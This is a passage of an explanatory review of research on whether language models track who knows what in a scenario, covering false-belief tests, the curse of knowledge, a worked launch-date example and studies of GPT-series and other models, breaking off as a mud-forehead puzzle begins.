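# Do language models track who knows what among the agents in a scenario?

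## What tracking who knows what involves

People who share a conversation or a task have seen and heard different things. For example, one may have missed a meeting, and another may have read an email that nobody else opened. To follow what is going on, a person has to track each participant's *epistemic state*, meaning what that participant knows, believes and is unaware of at a given moment. People do this routinely when they read novels, negotiate or decide what to leave out of a story. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need to do the same when they answer questions about a story, summarise a meeting, or work alongside people and other AI agents. Whether they do it correctly and consistently is disputed.

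Psychologists treat tracking who knows what as part of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions and emotions to oneself and others. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling with problems and had her pick the photograph of the solution. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because positing them helps to predict behaviour. They deliberately left for later the question of whether the chimpanzee's inferences were accurate and complete. That question is central to tracking who knows what, because a model that attributes beliefs to everyone at a meeting isn't much help if the beliefs are wrong.

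### Knowledge, belief and access

Knowing something takes more than believing it. According to *The Analysis of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers hold that people know something only if it is true, they believe it, and they aren't just making a lucky guess. Someone who confidently predicts a coin toss for no reason and turns out to be right had a true belief but didn't know the result. Philosophers still disagree about what else knowledge requires. In everyday speech, people often use "know" more loosely. A friend who asks whether Eugene "knows" about his surprise party may only want to find out whether he believes there will be one.

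The looser sense is enough for most questions about characters in a story, as long as one tracks where the belief came from. *Information access* is whether an agent saw, heard, read or could infer a piece of information. *Language users as problem solvers* (Keysar, 1998) uses "perspective" for the same thing. An *information asymmetry* exists when some agents have information that others lack. An agent who lacks the information may be ignorant, like someone who never heard that a product was launching. Or the agent may hold a *false belief*, one that does not match the facts, often because the agent missed a change.

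The standard test for attributing false beliefs is the Sally-Anne task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted it from a puppet play by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner and gave it to autistic children and two control groups of children. In the version retold in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The child then has to say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. Answering "under the couch" to both questions only reports where the sandwich is, whereas saying that Sally will look on the table involves predicting her behaviour from a belief the child knows is false.

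The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had left the sandwich alone, a child who follows Sally's beliefs and a child who just reports where the sandwich is would both correctly answer "on the table." Bloom and German (2000) explain that the belief must differ from reality for a correct prediction to show that the child thinks Sally's belief, rather than the state of the world, causes her action. They add that the task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child also has to follow what two characters do.

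### The launch date

Most real situations involve more people and more ways of finding things out. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are preparing a product launch, which all four know is set for Wednesday. Ana, Ben and Chloe meet while Dev is on leave. While Ben is out of the room taking a call, Ana gets a message that the launch has moved to Friday and tells Chloe. Neither of them tells Ben when he comes back. Chloe's minutes give the new date and list Ana, Ben and herself as present, without mentioning Ben's call. Dev reads the minutes that evening. The others don't find out, and they hadn't expected him to look while on leave.

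Each row of the table shows one person's beliefs at the end of the day about the date. "Wrong" marks a false belief.

| | Own belief | Thinks Ana believes | Thinks Ben believes | Thinks Chloe believes | Thinks Dev believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Friday (knows) | – | Wednesday | Friday | Wednesday (wrong) |
| **Ben** | Wednesday (wrong) | Wednesday (wrong) | – | Wednesday (wrong) | Wednesday (wrong) |
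| **Chloe** | Friday (knows) | Friday | Wednesday | – | Wednesday (wrong) |
| **Dev** | Friday (knows) | Friday | Friday (wrong) | Friday | – |

*Belief order* is the depth of nesting. "Ben believes the launch is on Wednesday" is a first-order belief, and the "own belief" column lists four of these. "Ana thinks Ben believes the launch is on Wednesday" is second-order, and the other columns list twelve of these. Six of the twelve are wrong. Ben is wrong about all three of the others because he missed the news. Ana and Chloe are wrong only about Dev. Dev has the right date but is wrong about Ben, because the minutes left out the call.

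A correct record must include all of these mistakes. If you ask a model what Dev thinks Ben believes, the correct answer is "Friday", even though Ben doesn't believe that.

The record also changes over time. Before Ben's call, all sixteen entries are Wednesday. Ana's news changes four of them to Friday: Ana's own belief, Chloe's, and what each thinks the other believes. Ben's return changes none, though a model that treats everyone now in the room as informed will make a mistake here. Dev's reading of the minutes makes the last four changes, all in Dev's row.

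A model can either read about this scenario or take part in it. In the *observer setting*, it reads about the four agents and answers questions. *Explicit questions* ask directly what an agent knows or believes ("When does Ben think the launch is?"). *Applied questions* can be answered only by considering what an agent knows or believes, but don't ask about it directly ("Which evening will Ben work late to finish testing?"). The Sally-Anne question about where Sally will look is an applied question.

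In the *participant setting*, the model speaks or acts as one of the agents. Suppose it plays Chloe, and Ben mentions that he'll be working late on Tuesday. Without being asked about Ben's beliefs, the model has to infer from this remark that he still has the old date, and then act on that. Once Chloe tells him "it's Friday now", the model also has to update Ben's row in the record, because he has now been told the new date.

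### How the record grows

Tracking four people's beliefs about one date takes sixteen entries, even when nesting stops at two levels. With *n* agents, a single fact gives *n* first-order attributions, one for each agent. Each agent also has a belief about what each of the others believes, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) second-order attributions. Third-order attributions add one more link to each of those chains. The new link can be any agent except the one just before it, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)² of them. A chain can return to the agent it started with, as when Dev thinks that Ana thinks that Dev believes the launch is on Wednesday. Dev is right about what Ana thinks, because Dev read the minutes unseen.

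With four agents, one fact gives 4 first-order, 12 second-order and 36 third-order knowledge states to track, or 52 in all. Ten facts give 520. Adding a fifth agent raises the total for one fact from 52 to 105.

Beliefs about beliefs can be embedded indefinitely, but Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps, after which people grow uncomfortable. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that has models write out the beliefs of every character in a story, stops at the third order because its annotators found too little reliable evidence in the stories for anything deeper.

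A good tracker doesn't have to store 520 separate items. That is the number of questions with a definite answer, and a reader can derive most of the answers when they come up. In the launch story, nearly everything follows from a few facts about access: Ben was out when Ana spoke, Ana and Chloe both know that he was, the minutes omit it, and nobody saw Dev reading. To derive the answers, a reader needs to know who witnessed whose access, which is easy to miss in a long text because it tends to appear in half a sentence about someone taking a call.

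### Two kinds of error, and the curse of knowledge

A model *over-attributes* when it credits an agent with information the agent could not have, as when it says Ben expects a Friday launch. It *under-attributes* when it denies an agent information the agent did receive, as when it says Dev still expects Wednesday. Both errors also occur with higher-order beliefs, such as what one agent thinks another knows. A model that says Ana thinks Dev knows about Friday over-attributes, because it credits Ana with knowing about Dev's evening reading.

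Someone who has read the whole text will probably over-attribute knowledge more often than they under-attribute it, because they know everything that any of the characters knows. If they mistakenly attribute some of their own knowledge to a character, they can only add to what the character seems to know. Under-attribution needs some other cause, such as overlooking the line about the minutes.

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber call this leak in people the "curse of knowledge": better-informed people fail to ignore their private information when they reproduce the judgments of less-informed ones. Their participants failed even when ignoring it was in their own interest, and trading in a market only halved the effect. In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom report the same bias in 3- to 5-year-olds, more strongly in the younger ones. The children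 misjudged what another person knew only when they themselves knew more.

Adults also let their own knowledge bias their judgments of what others believe, though less than psychologists first thought. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom told adults about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. The adults then estimated where Vicki would look first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red a 34% chance, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it had moved. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times with larger samples and estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with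 0.47 in the original. They also doubt that the experiment cleanly measures egocentrism, because in two of the seven runs people rated the red container higher even when they knew that the violin was in the purple one.

Studies of reading come closer to what a language model does. In one of Keysar's stories, June recommends a restaurant to Mark, Mark has a poor dinner there, and the next day he tells her it was "marvelous, just marvelous". June doesn't know how the dinner went. Readers still thought she was more likely to hear sarcasm when they knew the dinner had been bad than when they knew it had been good. The result was the same when Mark left a note instead of speaking, so readers weren't just imagining a tone of voice. Klin and Weingartner (2009), in *Who Knows What?*, found the same kind of error when one character read a message meant for another.

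The cause of the error is less clear. *Illusory transparency revisited* (2000) replicated Keysar's result and then added stories that left out how things had gone. Readers were just as likely to judge the remarks in those stories sarcastic, which counts against the idea that privileged information had misled them. Its explanation is that readers assume characters are cooperative and mean to be understood. When a story gave a character a reason to hide a meaning, readers made appropriate use of what they knew.

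Keysar does not think his readers lost track of who knew what. He cites other research in which readers were very good at tracking this, and a variant in which Mark hates the dinner but says "marvelous" to spare June's feelings. Readers of that version also knew the dinner was bad, but the effect vanished. It should have remained if readers were confused about what June knew. Keysar argues that they knew what June knew but did not use that knowledge when they judged how she would take the remark.

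These findings are about people, and a language model might not share the bias. But a model in the observer setting is in the same position as Keysar's readers. Its input includes "Friday", which is true and is the last date the text mentions.

### What one right answer shows

If a model correctly answers that Ben expects a Wednesday launch, it may have kept track of who was in the room. It may instead have repeated the first date in the text, or learned that stories in which someone leaves a room usually end with that person being wrong. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-recognition by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that passes the test without recognising itself, by making it move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

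With such shortcuts, a model can answer half the questions in the launch table correctly without tracking what anyone knows. A model that answers "Friday" to everything gets three of the four first-order questions right, and eight of the sixteen questions overall. A model that always answers "Wednesday" also gets eight right.

Even when a correct answer rests on real tracking, it shows only that the model tracked the belief in question. In an example from Bawatneh and colleagues, Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. Bob missed the move, so he should look in the box and suppose that Alice also thinks the ball is there. A model can correctly say where Bob will look but still get wrong what he thinks Alice believes, and asking only where Bob will look would not reveal that error.

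Errors also come in clusters. If a model misses Ben's exit from the meeting, five of the sixteen entries go wrong together. If it misses Dev and the minutes, four go wrong, all in Dev's row, so questions about what Ana, Ben or Chloe believes won't reveal the mistake. If errors were independent, a model that was right 95% of the time on each of the 52 attributions would get the whole record right only about 7% of the time.

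### Four views

Researchers interpret the evidence on language models in four main ways. The most favourable reading is that models track what characters believe, because they pass false-belief tests that psychologists designed for people. Sceptics argue that the models rely on surface cues, because the same models fail after small changes to a story that would not trouble a person. Work on conversation suggests looking for *common ground*, which is what participants take to be shared among them. On this view, people build common ground by acknowledging what others say and asking questions, and a model cannot simply extract it from a transcript. The fourth view, which is close to Keysar's account of his readers, is that models can work out what others know but often fail to use it when they decide what to say or do.

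## The case that models track what characters believe

Language models learn by predicting the next word of huge amounts of human writing, which is full of people who are wrong about things. Suppose that in a story, John comes home to play with his cat, which somebody moved from a basket to a box while he was out. A model will predict the next sentence better if it tracks both where the cat is and where John thinks it is. On this view, models learned to do this without being programmed to, because it helps with prediction, just as they learned arithmetic and translation.

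### Kosinski's false-belief tests

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) presented the first evidence to attract wide attention. Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive versions of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The version from May 2020 solved about 40% of them, the one from January 2022 solved 70%, and the one from November 2022 solved 90%.

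A model could have earned those scores by assuming that the character in the story is always wrong. Kosinski tried to rule this out in a revised version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), which the journal PNAS published in 2024. Half of the tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern, like the story of John and the cat. In the other half, a character finds a container with the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. The second is an applied question, in which "chocolate" is the right word only because the label has misled Sam.

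Each task also has three versions in which the character is right. In one, Sam looks inside the bag; in another, the label is correct; and in the third, a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. The call informs Sam, as the minutes informed Dev in the launch story, so a model that assumes anyone who missed something doesn't know about it will get this version wrong. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions, making eight stories with two prompts each. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

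After the changes, the November 2022 model's score fell from 90% to 20%. The score of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model in mid-2023, fell only from 95% to 75%, which is about the level of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children. The smallest models solved none of the tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the prompts right would solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve about 72%. So the jump from 20% to 75% may reflect a fairly modest improvement on individual prompts, and a model that solved no tasks may still have got most prompts right. The scoring also makes the comparison with children conservative, because studies of children usually apply a looser standard.

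Kosinski also gave GPT-4 one story of each type a sentence at a time and repeated both prompts after every sentence. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave nearly 100% probability to John looking there. When Mark moved the cat to the box, that probability correctly stayed the same, while GPT-4's prediction of the cat's actual location changed to the box. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing that GPT-4 keeps a record of both the cat's location and John's belief, and updates each separately as the story progresses.

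### Adults and the curtains

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with 250 adults on five tests. The models, all in use in 2023, were GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Follow-up experiments brought the number of people to 1,907. Four of the tests were public and could have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new items for them with the same logic but different content.

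People and all three models scored near 100% on false-belief tests, with both old and new items. GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters in stories lie or bluff. It did worse than people on the faux pas test, which bears most directly on who knows what.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. People infer from the remark that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new, much as Chloe could infer from Ben's plan to work late on Tuesday that he still had the old launch date. When asked whether Lisa knew, GPT-4 usually replied that the story doesn't make this clear. Only two of 349 answers said that the speaker knew, so the problem wasn't that GPT-4 attributed too much knowledge to speakers.

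Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. That wasn't decisive, because a model that always picks "didn't know" would have done equally well. They therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that they didn't, or was neutral. Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction for both of the others, as people's did. Llama 2, which had outscored people on the original test, didn't distinguish the knowledgeable speakers from the neutral ones. It seems to have had a bias towards "didn't know", which was always the correct answer on the original test.

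Strachan and colleagues call GPT-4's behaviour "hyperconservatism", meaning that it makes the inference but doesn't commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI trained it to avoid making things up. The follow-up supports this interpretation. On the neutral stories, where the text doesn't settle the matter, GPT-4 answered "unsure" about 47% of the time, compared with 9% for people, and "unsure" is arguably the better answer there. Still, the fourth view, that models infer but don't use what they infer, would also lead us to expect a model that infers what Lisa knew but doesn't say so when asked directly.

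### Beliefs about beliefs

Kosinski's tasks test only what one character believes. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories of about 200 words, with three to five characters each, and 20 true-or-false statements per story. Half of the statements concern nested mental states. The other half concern plain facts and are just as complex, to check that a model can follow the story and a long sentence. Models answered without any written reasoning. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "true" and "false" as the next word.

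For comparison, 29,259 people in the UK each judged one statement. Street and colleagues scored the majority answer to each statement, so the human score is probably higher than a typical person's.

The table gives the percentage of mental-state statements that each group judged correctly. Street and colleagues seem to count the reader's own thought as a level, so their second order is roughly a first-order belief in this report's terms.

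| Order, in Street and colleagues' count | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 around the turn of 2024, when it was still OpenAI's leading model. Its lead over people at the sixth order, which they emphasize, isn't statistically significant, though people's lead at the fifth order is. Each order was tested with only 14 different statements. To explain the dip at the fourth order, they suggest that people may bring in a new mental process at the fifth and that GPT-4 may have learned the resulting pattern from human text. A simpler explanation would be that a few of the fourth-order statements were hard, though the researchers looked for something odd in them and found nothing.

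The other three models did badly. GPT-3.5 scored 52%, and Google's LaMDA scored 50% because it answered "true" to everything. Google's PaLM scored 59%. Flan-PaLM has the same size and initial training, but Google also trained it to follow instructions, and it scored 84%, so size alone evidently wasn't enough to do well.

### From scores to an ability

In these studies, scores rose as models grew and improved. They held up on stories that the models could not have memorised, and for GPT-4 they mostly held up under controls that reverse the right answer. The argument is that a general ability to follow what characters believe explains these results more simply than a surface trick does. A trick would have to work on stories about popcorn bags, moved cats and what one person thinks another thinks about a family quarrel, and still give the right answer when a detail such as a cousin's phone call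 reverses it.

Kosinski adds that scores on his two kinds of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, which he takes as a sign of a single underlying factor. This is weak evidence, because his models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two skills will rise together across a range that wide. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models 13 psychological tasks, from repeating digits to false-belief stories. One dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the log of model size. Grouping the tasks by psychological category, with the two theory-of-mind tasks together, predicted scores no more reliably than random groupings did. So Kosinski's correlation may just reflect how capable each model is overall.

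A defender can accept that. If general competence at reading includes getting characters' beliefs right, it doesn't much matter whether the model has a special faculty for them. Kosinski draws on Alan Turing's point that it makes little practical difference whether something has a mental capacity or only behaves as if it does. But this reply relies entirely on behaviour, so models have to behave the same way outside the test. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for the approach already used in research on animal minds, where researchers test rival explanations such as learned associations one by one and build the case from converging evidence.

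Defenders also respond to the models' best-known failures, which occur on stories with small alterations such as a transparent bag. Kosinski suggests that a model may simply not understand transparency. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which stating explicitly what a character can see removed many of the errors. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, and people failed half of them too.

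### Newer models and harder questions

Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four answered every first-order Sally-Anne question correctly, and only Grok-3-mini erred on the second-order ones, by merging what two characters knew. The test used only three stories at each order, and some of the models wrote in their reasoning that this was a classic false-belief test.

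The researchers also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. Asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, so they more reliably reach answers they could already find, but doesn't give them a new ability. Even with reasoning, every model did badly on two kinds of altered story.

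Researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on theory-of-mind tasks, and making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. The multiple-choice format caused some of the difficulty, as DeepSeek-R1 did much better on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, without the answer options.

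Newer models may avoid the curse of knowledge. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* gave OpenAI models the story of Vicki's violin, which Birch and Bloom had used with adults. GPT-5 put the chance of her looking in the red container, where the violin was, at about 0% whether or not it had been told the violin was there. The older GPT-4o was erratic, giving the correct container 43% when it hadn't been told where the violin was and about 77% when it had. Strachan and colleagues had offered a reason to expect models to avoid the curse. The hard part of a false-belief task for people is setting aside their own view of the situation, and a model may have no such view.

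The classic first-order tasks haven't separated the best models from people since 2023, but weaker models still score lower than people on them. On Strachan's false-belief items, the 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested averaged 77%, compared with 98% for people, though seven of the nine largest did at least as well as the human average.

Models can get perfect scores on higher-order tests too. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 on Hi-ToM by having them build up each character's perspective in turn. But many nested questions are easier than they look. "What does Ana think Chloe thinks Ana believes?" is a third-order question about the launch, yet a single event, Ana telling Chloe, settles every layer of it. "What does Ben think?" and "What does Ana think Ben thinks?" have the same answer, so a model can skip a layer and still answer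 correctly. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many separate events each question depends on and found that only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on four.

They then wrote questions in which every layer does depend on a different event. GPT-6 Sol's score when answering directly fell from 92% at the first order to 32.5% at the fourth. The average for four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 73.5% to 20%. These results undercut the idea that a high score on older nested questions demonstrates deep tracking. They don't show that people are better, because people scored about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders combined, though unlike the models they couldn't reread the stories.

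A further result from You and colleagues partly supports the favourable view. They had a model read each story once and write down who witnessed each event and who knew about it. An ordinary program then worked out the nested answers. Average accuracy across all orders rose to 77%, compared with 55% when the models reasoned step by step. So the models mostly got the facts about access right but made mistakes in combining them.

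### What the view predicts

If models track what characters believe, rewording a story shouldn't change their answers as long as every character has still seen and heard the same things. An edit that changes what a character has seen or heard should change the answers to match. Models that track beliefs could still fail sometimes, but the failures should have other causes, such as missing that people can see into a transparent bag or avoiding a definite answer, and should become rarer as models improve.

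If models track what characters believe, their mistakes about beliefs should grow no faster than their mistakes about facts as texts get longer. A model might overlook Ben's phone call in a 100-page transcript, but then it should also make mistakes about who was in the room. If it correctly reports that Ben was out and nobody told him the news, but wrongly says he expects a Friday launch, forgetting doesn't explain the error. Street and colleagues' factual statements allow a small version of this comparison, though their stories were only 200 words long. GPT-4 scored 94% on facts and 89% on mental states, while people scored 98% and 90%, so the gap was no wider for the model.

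The view also predicts that some pattern of activity inside the network represents Ben's belief separately from the real date. The model should use that same pattern to answer what Ben thinks, which evening he will work late and what Ana expects him to say. Changing the pattern to represent Friday instead of Wednesday should then change the first two answers together, but not the model's answer about the real launch date.

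## The case that correct answers come from surface cues

Sceptics attribute the same good scores to a familiar script. People had been retelling the Sally-Anne story for decades by the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and in most versions someone leaves, something is moved, and the person who left is wrong about it. A model that has learned this script can answer most false-belief questions without working out what anyone saw. It would say that Ben still expects a Wednesday launch because he left the room, even if someone told him about the change when he came back.

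The two explanations predict different answers when a story looks familiar but has a different correct answer. If Ana had texted Ben the new date during his call, a model that tracks what Ben has been told would switch its answer to Friday, while a model that follows the script would stay with Wednesday.

### Familiar stories with one detail changed

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made changes of this kind to Kosinski's stories and tested GPT-3.5, the model that had done best in Kosinski's first study. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87%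 when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In the story about the cat, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat from the basket to the box. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket. This error is harder to excuse than the one about the transparent bag, because a reader needs no knowledge of materials to see that Mark knows where he put the cat.

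GPT-3.5 did answer one of the transparent-bag prompts correctly. Ullman had it complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with her find, and it favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. He had first reported an error on this prompt, then found that an extra space in it had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. Because such a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a single failure should be treated as cautiously as a single success.

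*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) expanded Ullman's changes into a test of 183 items. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects, but none when the containers were transparent or the object sat on them instead of in them. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on those two changes. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so zero suggests that GPT-4 was giving the answer that fit the original stories, and doing so more consistently than the older model. Yet GPT-4 scored 83% when someone told the character that the object had moved, and a model that only repeated the original answer would have got those stories wrong.

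In the clearest example, which has no transparent containers, Michal watches Natalie put a ring in box A, then moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" Michal moving the ring. It answered as if Natalie had left before the move, which would have made her belief false.

Shapira and colleagues suggest why models might be biased toward predicting that a character is mistaken. Writers seldom mention the obvious, and a character who is right about everything makes a dull story, so a model trained on their work learns to predict surprising endings. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as important, including an irrelevant label.

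Some altered stories are also ambiguous. In one of Ullman's, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. But the story keeps its original last line, in which John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably wonder whether John is sure that Mark moved the cat.

### What goes wrong with the transparent container

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the exact step at which models fail. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

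To answer "ice cream", a reader has to assume, without being told, that people can see into transparent containers, that someone who reads a label is looking at the container, and that someone who looks at ice cream recognises it. It follows that Anna knows what she has found and that her delight is about ice cream. Pi and colleagues added these steps to 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times.

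| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the container is "transparent") | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |

Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. That counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models may not understand transparency, and against Keller and Eisenmann's similar point that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 failed to infer that Anna knew what she could see. The last two rows are controls, which show that a longer story or a mention of Anna's mind helps much less than stating that she recognised the ice cream.

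Defenders can point out that GPT-4 used Anna's knowledge correctly once the story stated it, and that the extra sentence made the story no more like a textbook example. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, but that its theory of mind is less robust than a person's. The result is worse than that conclusion suggests for the claim that GPT-4 tracks who knows what. Tracking knowledge mostly means working out what people know from what they can see, and the phrase "recognises what is inside" gave the model that information directly.

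### How much the statistics of language can explain

*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* also describes using a language model as a baseline to test how much of people's own performance could come from patterns in language. If the model's word predictions fully account for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. If what a character saw affects people's answers in ways those predictions don't explain, people must be drawing on something else, such as social experience or an innate ability.

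Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 12 stories. In one, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket while John either watches or is away. The last sentence is either "John thinks the book is in the" (an explicit question) or "John looks for the book in the" (an applied one). Every version mentions both places twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last. This made 16 versions of each story, or 192 passages in total.

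For each passage, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

If a model tracks John's belief, its log odds should be positive when he was away and negative when he watched. The log odds shifted reliably in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models. Average accuracy was 56%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 83% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. No model's predictions fully accounted for how John's presence affected people's answers.

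The researchers balanced the order in which the places came up, so the 14 models can't have succeeded just by repeating the last place mentioned. But the models could still have learned another surface cue, that a character who leaves usually goes back to the first place.

Models also favoured the original place more after "thinks" than after "looks", whether or not John had seen the move. People showed the same bias, and its size was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks it's in the box" weakly implies that it isn't, since a speaker who agreed with John could have said "knows". A model could learn that association from text alone. In the launch story, the association would help a model answer correctly about Ben, who is wrong about the date, but "Dev thinks the launch is on" would bias the answer towards Wednesday even though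 Dev has read the minutes. A gap between explicit and applied questions may therefore come partly from the verbs.

The models in this study were small, the largest having around 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and they completed each sentence without reasoning first. Trott and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which they expect might do better.

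### From beliefs to actions and back

A model that has a theory of how minds work should apply the same theory everywhere. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this with two made-up worlds with the same logic. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either, but he has beliefs about what they contain, and he may dislike one of the fruits. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes.

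The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked it to predict which container Jason would open. They then compared its predictions with those of simple rule-based programs. GPT-4o's predictions matched the program that took beliefs, desires and effort into account better than they matched programs that ignored one or more of these. The test was easy because the box is the right answer 85% of the time.

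In the second world, a character at a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, but isn't sure which is the action film and which is the romance. Every situation corresponds to one in the fruit world, so GPT-4o's predictions should have matched closely across the two, but they correlated at only 0.48. The researchers also reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the character's action and asking it to infer the mental state behind it. Across the two worlds, its inferences about desires correlated at 0.18 and its inferences about beliefs at 0.78.

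The last test fed GPT-4o's own inferences back to it. Suppose Jason crosses the room to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples. When told that Jason dislikes apples, with everything else the same, it should predict that he crosses the room. GPT-4o was not fully consistent in either world, even though the test accepted any inferred mental state that would produce the action. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its answers do not come from a single model of how minds cause behaviour.

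The study is stronger evidence against a general theory of mind than against tracking who knows what, because beliefs carried over best between the worlds. Some of the difference between the worlds may be sensible, since waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps for an orange. Muchovej and colleagues report no scores for people, who might not be perfectly consistent either. They tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but they expect other models to behave similarly.

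### A puzzle about who can know what

Some puzzles can't be solved without working out what other people know. In one, Mia and Leo have been playing in the mud. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Mia's forehead is muddy and Leo's is clean. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks them, in rounds, whether they know if their own forehead is muddy.

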